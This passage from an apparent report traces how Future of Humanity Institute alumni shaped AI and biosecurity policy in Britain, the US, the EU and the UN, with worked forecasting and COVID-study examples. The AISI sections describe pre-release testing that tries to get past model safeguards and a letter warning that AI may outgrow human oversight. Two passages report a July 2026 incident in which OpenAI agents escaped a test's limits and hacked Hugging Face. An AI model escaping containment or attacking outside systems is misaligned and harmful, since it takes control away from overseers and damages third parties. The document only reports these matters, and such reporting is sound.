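The nuclear promise is weaker because it does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack. A human would still make the decision, but perhaps based on an AI system's report. The chief risk officer, a job that many banks already have, would have been responsible for checking how every department handled its risks. A head of resilience can guide departments and promote good practice, but departments can more easily ignore guidance.

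A match between a proposal and a later policy is weak evidence that the proposal caused the policy. A House of Lords committee that heard from many witnesses also called for a government chief risk officer in December 2021. Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI a year after the release of ChatGPT, when it had plenty of other reasons to want AI experts. *Future Proof* may have mattered most by giving officials worked-out ideas before they needed them, but that kind of influence is rarely documented.

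The centre still has close links with GovAI, FHI's successor. Hamish Hobbs, the centre's director of AI policy, and Jess Whittlestone, a senior adviser, are both GovAI affiliates. That affiliation alone does not make either of them an FHI alumnus.

### Jade Leung's route into government

Leung was head of research and partnerships at GovAI from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She was the first person in that job and spent her first two years also finishing an Oxford doctorate on AI governance, according to an OECD profile, *Jade Leung*. GovAI was then a team within FHI, so she counts as a former FHI employee, although it is unclear which part of the university paid her.

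She moved to OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser and later became its governance lead (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). In 2023 she left to become chief technology officer of the newly formed AISI (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025).

Two papers from that year connect her research with her government work. One was Shevlane's study of testing models for extreme risks, and Leung then helped build a public body that runs such tests. The other, *Frontier AI Regulation*, led by Anderljung, argued that governments would also need safety standards for the most advanced models, ways to see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the rules. Britain acted on the first paper's ideas much sooner than on the second's.

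The government made Leung the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in August 2025. She replaced Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI. Her new duties went beyond safety. According to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she was to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects, with economic growth as a central aim. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

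On 23 September 2026, the government announced that Leung would leave both her full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances and take two advisory roles (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

| Post | Dates | What she could do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief technology officer, AISI | 2023 to September 2026 | Build and lead AISI's technical work, but not compel a company to cooperate |
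| Prime Minister's adviser on AI | August 2025 to September 2026 | Report directly to the Prime Minister and, at first, the technology secretary, but not give departments orders |
| Vice-Chair, AISI | Announced September 2026 | Give strategic advice without running the technical work |
| Security Advisor, AI Taskforce | Announced September 2026 | Advise the unit that directs the government's AI strategy |

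She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

Andy Burnham set up the AI Taskforce after becoming Prime Minister in July 2026. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan leads it as minister, and Ollie Ilott is the senior official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Cabinet Office's launch announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), dealt almost entirely with growth and better public services. Leung's new role therefore puts a safety specialist alongside a unit with a strong interest in adopting AI quickly, but she can only advise it.

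Coverage of her rise barely mentioned FHI. The government's 2025 announcement mentioned only her work at AISI, and the trade press put OpenAI in its headlines. This suggests that ministers were by then drawn to her experience at AISI and OpenAI, though she had developed her expertise at Oxford before OpenAI hired her.

### What AISI does and what it cannot do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It is best known for testing models before companies release them. A company gives AISI access to a model, AISI's staff look for dangerous abilities and try to get past the model's safeguards, and the company can then fix what they find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It also says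 that safety institutes in several other countries, including the United States, use Inspect, the free software AISI wrote for running such tests.

AISI also does research that doesn't depend on early access. It compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed ones. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments therefore have less time to repair their computer systems before open models catch up. In another study, published in *Science*, AISI ran large experiments on how AI chatbots persuade people.

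AISI is small for all this work. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said it had over a hundred technical staff. But it has moved closer to the Prime Minister. It used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham abolished in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. Responsibility for AISI then passed to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, although AISI's website still listed it under the old department at the end of November.

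None of this gives AISI legal power over a company, so its access to new models depends on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI lost access for 17 days. A request from the US government can therefore interrupt AISI's access even when the companies have no dispute with it.

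MPs described the same weakness in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's "invaluable work" but pointed out that it is not a regulator. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company can release it anyway. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. For instance, the government has no statutory right to see models and lacks adequate powers to stop a release, and companies have no general duty to report serious incidents.

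Ministers had been undecided about new laws. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who considered this an overstatement, since copyright owners generally enforce their rights by suing and the state does not ban the training itself. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would do little about models that American and Chinese companies train at home and offer to British users.

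By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government then proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would allow the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, companies could have to answer AISI's requests. Enforcing the clause against a company with few staff or assets in Britain would still be difficult.

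More power might also make companies less open with AISI, since its researchers could then punish them, and might deter technical experts who prefer research to inspection. The committee wanted the government to protect both voluntary cooperation and AISI's ability to recruit. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The government could avoid the problem by leaving AISI as a research body and giving the legal powers to a separate regulator that uses its findings.

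Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British firms become trusted evaluators of AI, and they want an official accreditation body to certify the firms that meet its requirements. Private evaluators would also have difficulty getting access to models, but companies would have a commercial reason to grant it if public bodies bought only AI systems that a certified firm had checked.

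### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI lacks formal power but has had the Prime Minister's attention. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The government published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

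*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes an exchange in which Burnham read two passages to a committee of senior MPs. In one, the directors said it was highly uncertain how far the acceleration would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the other, they said that, on the current course, AI's abilities might outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this too. The directors did not give a date or probability for this in either passage.

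The idea would have been familiar at FHI, where self-improving AI was one of the main worries behind *Superintelligence*. But that does not make the letter FHI's work, since Leung did not sign it, neither director is known to be an FHI alumnus, and AISI could observe directly what the companies were doing.

Burnham acted on the warning at once. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and four guardrails for other countries to agree on:

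- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and wants an agreement during Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. The Budget also provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this money AISI will get.

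Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of his committee's own. The principles do cover independent checks and incident reporting, two of the ten gaps the committee identified. But Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate, and his four points did not include a legal right to see models or stop a release. Although only twelve days had passed since the committee's report, Burnham attributed the new approach to AISI, foreign leaders and the AI companies, which shows how hard it is to trace a policy to one piece of parliamentary advice.

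### The argument over access

In September 2023 Politico reported that people associated with effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. Critics complained that a small, like-minded group had won unusual access to the government, and that the group's fear of human extinction was distracting from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

The organisations overlap. Open Philanthropy was the most important funder of both FHI and the early GovAI. In November 2026, GovAI's affiliates included Leung, Hobbs, Whittlestone and Elizabeth Seger, a former GovAI research scholar who is now a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute. A minister could consult AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Tony Blair Institute, speak to a GovAI affiliate each time, and believe that three separate organisations had given advice. The affiliates may disagree with one another,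 but the minister should know about the connection.

Defenders can reply that few people in Britain worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI before ChatGPT, so a government that wanted advice on those risks had to ask this group. This argument is stronger for 2023 than for 2026, when thousands of people apply each year to work in the field and ministers have far more choice.

The concern has since spread well beyond the network. The eleven MPs on Byrne's committee come from three parties, and they had recent events to consider, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These incidents don't prove that AI threatens human survival, but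 they make it harder to treat loss of control as something only a few philosophers worry about.

There is less evidence that this concern has crowded out others. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms, which include damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. Yet in his October speech Narayan pointed to a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to a planned social media ban for under-16s. But Britain still had no general law on advanced AI, three years after several people from this network called for one in *Frontier AI Regulation*. If the network had outsized access, that access was much more effective at securing a research institute than binding rules, though a critic could answer that voluntary testing suited the companies very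 well.

The best-documented conflict of interest in 2026 involved Matt Clifford, who preceded Leung as the Prime Minister's adviser and has no known tie to FHI. He took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for Clifford to manage by recusing himself from particular decisions.

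## US government, think tanks and international bodies

Leung joined AISI under a Conservative government and kept her job when Labour took over. Someone in a comparable job in Washington might well have had to leave, because a new American president chooses about 4,000 political appointees, who hold most of the senior policymaking posts. The people they replace often go to think tanks, where they can publish plans and keep up their contacts. When their party returns to power, the new administration recruits from those think tanks.

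FHI researchers had other reasons to take this route. Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, which ruled out many researchers at an Oxford institute, but think tanks can hire foreigners. Congress and the federal agencies were also short of staff who understood AI. In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that both supporters and critics of outside AI advisers saw this shortage as the main reason for the advisers' influence.

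### Jason Matheny's career

Sandberg calls Jason Matheny an FHI alumnus, and Matheny has probably held more senior American posts than any other alumnus. According to his speaker biography for a 2016 effective altruism conference, he worked for FHI on existential risk. He therefore seems to have been an employee, although his job title and dates are unclear.

FHI was only one of Jason Matheny's early employers. The Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny* lists Oxford alongside the World Bank, Princeton and two other research centres. He also had a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, so he had plenty to offer a government apart from his work at FHI.

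Matheny became known for his work at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies. He started as a programme manager and became director in 2015. The director decides which research to fund but has no authority over how the agencies use the results.

Matheny also co-led the White House's 2016 plan for AI research under Barack Obama and joined its Select Committee on AI in 2018 under Donald Trump (CSET, *Jason Matheny*). Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on AI (RAND, *Jason Matheny*, 2023).

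In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank close to Congress. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before it opened and another $42 million in 2021. FHI also depended on Open Philanthropy but received far less from it. CSET's first grant alone was about three times as large as FHI's record award of 2018.

After Joe Biden became president in 2021, Matheny left CSET for the White House, a common move for think tank staff when administrations change. He led policy on technology and national security for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This job brought him closer to government decisions than any of his others.

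He stayed for little more than a year. RAND named him its sixth president and chief executive, starting on 5 July 2022 (RAND 2022). He arrived with three priorities, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022): making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in American public life. Preventing technological disaster was also a concern at FHI.

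Matheny was still RAND's president and chief executive in 2026. RAND (2026) quoted him under that title in May, and its *Leadership* page, partly updated in July, lists him first.

Under him, RAND has studied some of the situations that worried FHI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from advanced AI. They discussed what governments would need if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI all came close to collapse. The results record what the participants thought necessary and are not forecasts.

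FHI had hosted a similar exercise in September 2019, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge led a session to design *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition over AI. But RAND has run political and military games since the 1950s, so it had little need to learn the method from FHI.

### How a forecasting tournament works

Matheny set up the US government's forecasting tournaments as a programme manager at IARPA. Sandberg credits him with starting the tournaments that led to "superforecasting", though the psychologist Philip Tetlock had been testing experts' political forecasts since the 1980s. FHI had an interest in forecasting through its associate Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. It is unclear whether Matheny took any of these ideas from FHI.

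IARPA's main tournament began in 2011. University teams recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them for the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. IARPA scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did so much better than the rest that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two years.

The usual measure is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

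| Forecast | Probability | Penalty if they sign | Penalty if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of all three | 57% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Average of A and B | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the countries sign, A's penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The three individuals' average penalty is 0.23, but the penalty for their pooled forecast of 57% is 0.19. Because the penalty is a square, an averaged forecast never has a higher penalty than the average of the individual penalties, and it has a lower one whenever the individuals disagree.

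Pooling only the best forecasters' predictions can help further. If A and B had the best records on earlier questions, an organiser might use their average of 70%, which earns 0.09. The organiser has to choose them before the result is known, and one question is far too few to show who is good, since C would have beaten both if the talks had failed.

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30.

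Tetlock's team also moved the pooled figure further from 50%. If several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, someone who had seen all of it would probably be more confident than any of them.

Intelligence agencies can use the method because many of their questions have answers within months. It is much less suited to existential risk. In a 2022 tournament on the subject, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median specialist put it at 3%, a gap that months of discussion barely narrowed. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, and a good record on elections and ceasefires may not carry over to them.

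### Eric Drexler and others at CSET and RAND

At least two other people with clear FHI ties went to these think tanks. Ashwin Acharya, the research scholar who joined CSET in 2020, later also worked with RAND. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known as a founder of nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011 and became a senior research fellow. He now holds the same title at RAND Europe, where he studies how advanced AI could affect relations between countries, according to his *About the Author*. *Eric Drexler*, a profile by Forethought, a research group he is affiliated with, also lists both posts. His start date at RAND does not seem to be public.

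Drexler's best-known work on AI at FHI was *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report that departed from much of the institute's thinking. Researchers who worried about AI usually imagined a single powerful agent pursuing a goal. Drexler argued that people could get most of the same benefits from a large collection of AI services. One service might design a machine part, another might check the design and a third might write the control software, each with no goal beyond its task. He thought companies would prefer this arrangement because it resembles ordinary engineering.

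Drexler's report showed that useful AI need not be an agent. Sandberg thinks it anticipated much of what came with large language models, and people do use them for many separate tasks. But companies found that customers wanted agents as well, and have built some that work towards goals for long periods, including the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July 2026.

Other overlaps involve GovAI more than FHI. GovAI's list of affiliates and fellows in November 2026 included Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who advises RAND on AI. Helen Toner, the GovAI board member who co-wrote the malicious-use report, was CSET's interim executive director.

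### Fellows in Congress and the donors behind them

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Most of its early fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Horizon grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for that year's fellows.

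Horizon belonged to the same network as FHI, though it was not an FHI offshoot. FHI's main funder also funded Horizon, which sent fellows to CSET and RAND. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

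Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would lead Congress to write the wrong rules for harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the leading companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy had personal and financial links to two of those companies. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

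Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, called the placements a conflict of interest because fellows might help write laws that affected their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He compared Horizon to a supposedly independent foundation supplying foreign policy experts on behalf of a pro-Israel lobby group.

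The article also criticised RAND. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. In September Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, had emailed a licensing proposal to a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

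RAND replied that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished, that funders could not influence its findings, and that Matheny had no financial stake in Anthropic. Matheny left the trust that December. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said licensing would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller developers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which counts against the idea that the network was simply promoting what the company wanted.

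Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk or push particular policies. His account is harder to accept for the earliest fellows. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued a range of views. The Senate offices that replied said senators or their senior aides made the decisions.

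Fortune (2023) summarised the affair as influence wielded "covertly". That word is too strong for the fellowship, since Open Philanthropy listed the grant on its website, but it is a fair description of Alstott's email. The critics' strongest point was about disclosure. A senator's office can take a fellow's funding into account if it knows the source, but people outside the office can do so only if someone tells them.

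The critics' prediction about legislation has proved less accurate. Blumenthal's licensing plan has not become law, so the fellows' access did not secure the rule that worried Raji most. Even so, funding for AI policy groups continued. Within a week of Bordelon's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several more well-funded AI think tanks, most linked to effective altruism.

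### What changed in 2025

Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", the Washington Examiner reported. The executive action was evidently the order on AI that Biden signed at the end of that month. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Many other groups advised the White House on the order, but RAND had a better claim than most to have contributed.

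Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. An executive order needs no vote in Congress to make or undo, so influence gained through one can be lost quickly. That June, the administration changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests AI models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The export controls on advanced chips proved more durable, although the administration loosened some of them.

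The think tanks were much less exposed to a change of president than the policies were. Matheny had left the White House in 2022 and kept his job at RAND, which does research for the Army, the Air Force and other federal sponsors whichever party is in power. CSET belongs to a university. Horizon had placed fellows with Republicans as well as Democrats, and a senator can keep an adviser after the presidency changes hands. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was encouraging donations to Horizon, and applicants usually want a policy career already, but the figure still suggests that fellows stay in this work after their placements end.

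The network probably lost the sympathy of top officials. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, presented RAND's work as influence over Biden's AI policy, which was unlikely to help anyone seeking a job under Trump. But in September 2026 the White House insisted that American agencies review new models before AISI did, which suggests that the administration had come to care about testing advanced AI. The models' capabilities may have had more to do with this than anything a think tank had written.

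### Drafting Europe's code of practice

One former FHI researcher had a more direct part in writing rules in Europe. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so the European Commission's AI Office brought in independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how companies could meet them. About a thousand people took part in the consultations.

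Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had worked for the centre while it was still part of FHI, was a vice-chair of the group responsible for companies' internal governance. The final code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Companies that follow the safety and security chapter must assess severe risks before releasing a model, decide who is responsible internally for managing them, and report serious incidents. The GovAI team member who later criticised Google DeepMind's framework asked for the same clarity about responsibility.

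Anderljung could propose wording and argue for it, but he could not put the code into effect. The Commission and the member states decided whether it was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other way. The AI Office can use the Commission's authority to demand information and seek fines.

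Some of GovAI's recent fellows have joined the AI Office, where they are closer to enforcement than Anderljung was. They trained at GovAI years after it left Oxford, so their jobs are evidence of GovAI's influence and only indirectly of FHI's.

Other contacts between FHI and European lawmakers were brief. Allan Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Sandberg's report also has a photograph of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the Parliament. According to the caption, the photograph is from 2024, after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the Act in December 2023.

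### The International AI Safety Report and the UN

Carina Prunkl, a former FHI research scholar, was lead writer of the International AI Safety Report published in February 2026. Governments asked for the report after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to its advisory panel. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

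A lead writer can still influence which topics ministers read about and how certain the findings sound. Prunkl had experience turning concerns about AI into procedures. In 2021 she, Anderljung, Dafoe, Jan Leike and two others published a paper on requiring AI researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. GovAI says Stephen Clare, one of its affiliates, is lead writer of the next edition.

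Matheny is also a member of an OECD expert group on the future of AI, according to the OECD's *Jason Matheny*. The group can influence what officials from different countries discuss, but it cannot bind them.

FHI had been talking to international bodies well before its researchers joined them. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015 about AI and international security. A workshop with Finland's foreign ministry led to the 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy that John Halstead helped write. According to Sandberg, Toby Ord later advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risks, and he wrote about them for the 2020 Human Development Report. Britain's prime minister quoted Ord's book in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

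## Biosecurity organisations and pandemic policy

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors, so preventing misuse is largely up to governments, laboratories and companies. Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented FHI at the convention's meeting in Geneva in December 2017. Outside organisations can lobby diplomats at these meetings but cannot vote.

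He belonged to a small biosecurity team whose other best-known members were Piers Millett, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Biosecurity Research Group* page, FHI researchers advised the US National Academy of Sciences and a British government council on synthetic biology. They also directed safety and security for iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. The page also lists the US President's Council on Bioethics, but that council closed in 2009, years before FHI had a biosecurity team, so the list evidently includes earlier work by others at the institute.

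### Attribution, dangerous information and accidents

In 2020 Lewis was lead author of a paper on attribution, which means tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe of the governance team were among the co-authors. A government that can trace an organism this way may deter an attacker who would otherwise expect to stay anonymous, and an innocent laboratory could clear its name. But a mistaken attribution could start an international crisis, so investigators would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

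The team also worked on information hazards, findings that could do harm if people learned of them. Lewis, Millett, Snyder-Beattie and Anders Sandberg applied the idea to biotechnology in a 2019 paper with a co-author from Johns Hopkins University. A scientist who keeps a dangerous result private cannot stop somebody else from publishing it. FHI researchers called the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories have the same finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

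One possible answer is a "no-undercut" rule for journals and funders, which *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* (Nelson and Lewis, 2020) mentions but does not explain. Presumably, a journal that signed up would not publish work that another had rejected as too dangerous. But one overcautious editor could then keep useful research out of every participating journal.

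Laboratory accidents were the team's third policy topic. Nelson and Lewis point out that Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease came from a laboratory, as did the last known cases of smallpox and SARS. In 2021 Lewis and David Manheim published a dataset of 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016. It includes deliberate exposures, although Sandberg describes the incidents as escapes from laboratories. The dataset doesn't show how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many experiments went safely or how many accidents went unreported. In a later chapter (*Biosafety and Biosecurity*), Williams, Lewis and colleagues still found little data on accident rates and called for better monitoring.

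In September 2017 FHI released three papers on biological risks, which Conn (2017) summarised for the Future of Life Institute in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*. One discussed how funders should treat research that might endanger the public. In another, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that reducing the risk of extinction can be better value than reducing smaller biological risks, even on estimates that FHI called conservative.

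For example, a hypothetical £1 billion programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives among the eight billion people alive today, at £125,000 each. If extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives, the programme would save 808,000 expected lives at about £1,240 each. The cost per life therefore depends heavily on whether future people are counted. It also depends on the assumed reduction in risk, which no experiment can measure.

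### The forecasting site and the expansion that never happened

In early 2020 the biosecurity team noticed the new coronavirus and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project under Jan Kulveit, who worked at the institute from 2018 to 2023. They combined human forecasters' estimates with GLEAM, a computer simulation of how travel spreads disease. The project's website reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg, and the team prepared separate analyses for officials from several governments. Sandberg doesn't name the governments or say how they used the analyses, so the project's effect on policy is unknown.

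Kulveit wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn countries about a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the expansion did not happen. Ough reports that accepting the grant was too bureaucratically difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

This is probably the clearest example of Oxford's rules stopping a specific FHI project. The project was meant to warn of a second wave, which suggests that the offer came before the hiring freeze of late 2020. If so, the ordinary rules were enough to block it. The forecasts might not have been good anyway, since medium-range forecasts of COVID-19 depended on what governments and the public would do next and were difficult for everyone.

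### The study in *Science*

Jan Brauner and his colleagues asked which government measures had slowed the first wave. They recorded when 41 countries, most of them European, introduced and lifted measures between January and the end of May 2020, along with each country's confirmed cases and deaths. *Science* published the study in print in February 2021.

In their model, each country starts with its own reproduction number, the average number of people an infected person infects. Each measure in force lowers that number by some percentage. The model then calculates the expected cases and deaths, allowing for the delay between infection and a test result or death. A Bayesian calculation starts with a range of plausible percentages for each measure and narrows it to those that best fit the data from all the countries together.

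| Measure | Estimated reduction in transmission | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Limiting gatherings to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Closing some high-risk businesses | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Closing most non-essential face-to-face businesses | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16 to 54% |
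| Stay-at-home order, on top of the other measures | 13% | −5 to 31% |

Each percentage reduction applies to what remains after the previous one. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, limiting gatherings to ten people lowers that number to 1.74. Also closing schools and universities lowers it to 1.08, so the epidemic is still growing slightly. Closing most non-essential businesses as well lowers it to 0.79, so the epidemic shrinks, and adding a stay-at-home order lowers it only a little further, to 0.69.

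The 13% is only the additional effect of a stay-at-home order, because countries that issued one had usually closed schools and businesses already. An order on its own would have had a much larger effect, because it would also have kept people away from gatherings and shops.

The ranges are wide, and some include zero. Countries often introduced several measures within days of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Most closed schools and universities at nearly the same time, so the study could estimate only their combined effect. A more basic criticism of first-wave studies is that frightened people had begun to avoid each other before governments told them to. A model given only the dates of official measures may attribute some of the effect of that caution to a school closure. Brauner and his colleagues tested more than 200 variations of their data and assumptions and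 found the broad pattern fairly stable, but such tests cannot completely rule out an unmeasured cause.

Several of the same researchers later studied Europe's second wave, using regional data from seven countries. Closing schools, closing businesses and banning gatherings all reduced transmission less than in the first wave, and the difference was especially large for schools. The researchers thought safety measures and people's own precautions had already made these places less risky, so governments could not assume that the 2020 percentages would hold for later waves.

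Sandberg calls the first study one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of *Science*. That cannot be right if he means academic citations, since the journal's most cited papers have tens of thousands. He may mean mentions in the news and on social media.

He also lists the study among the biosecurity team's contributions, but many of its authors were AI researchers, most of whom returned to AI afterwards. Brauner, Sören Mindermann and Mrinank Sharma were doing doctorates in machine learning at Oxford. Mindermann became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Sharma led a safety research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. Kulveit now heads a group in Prague that studies how AI systems interact with each other and with people. Brauner helped Katja Grace with her 2023 survey of AI researchers, and another author,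 John Salvatier, had worked on her first survey before the pandemic.

### A national institute for biological security

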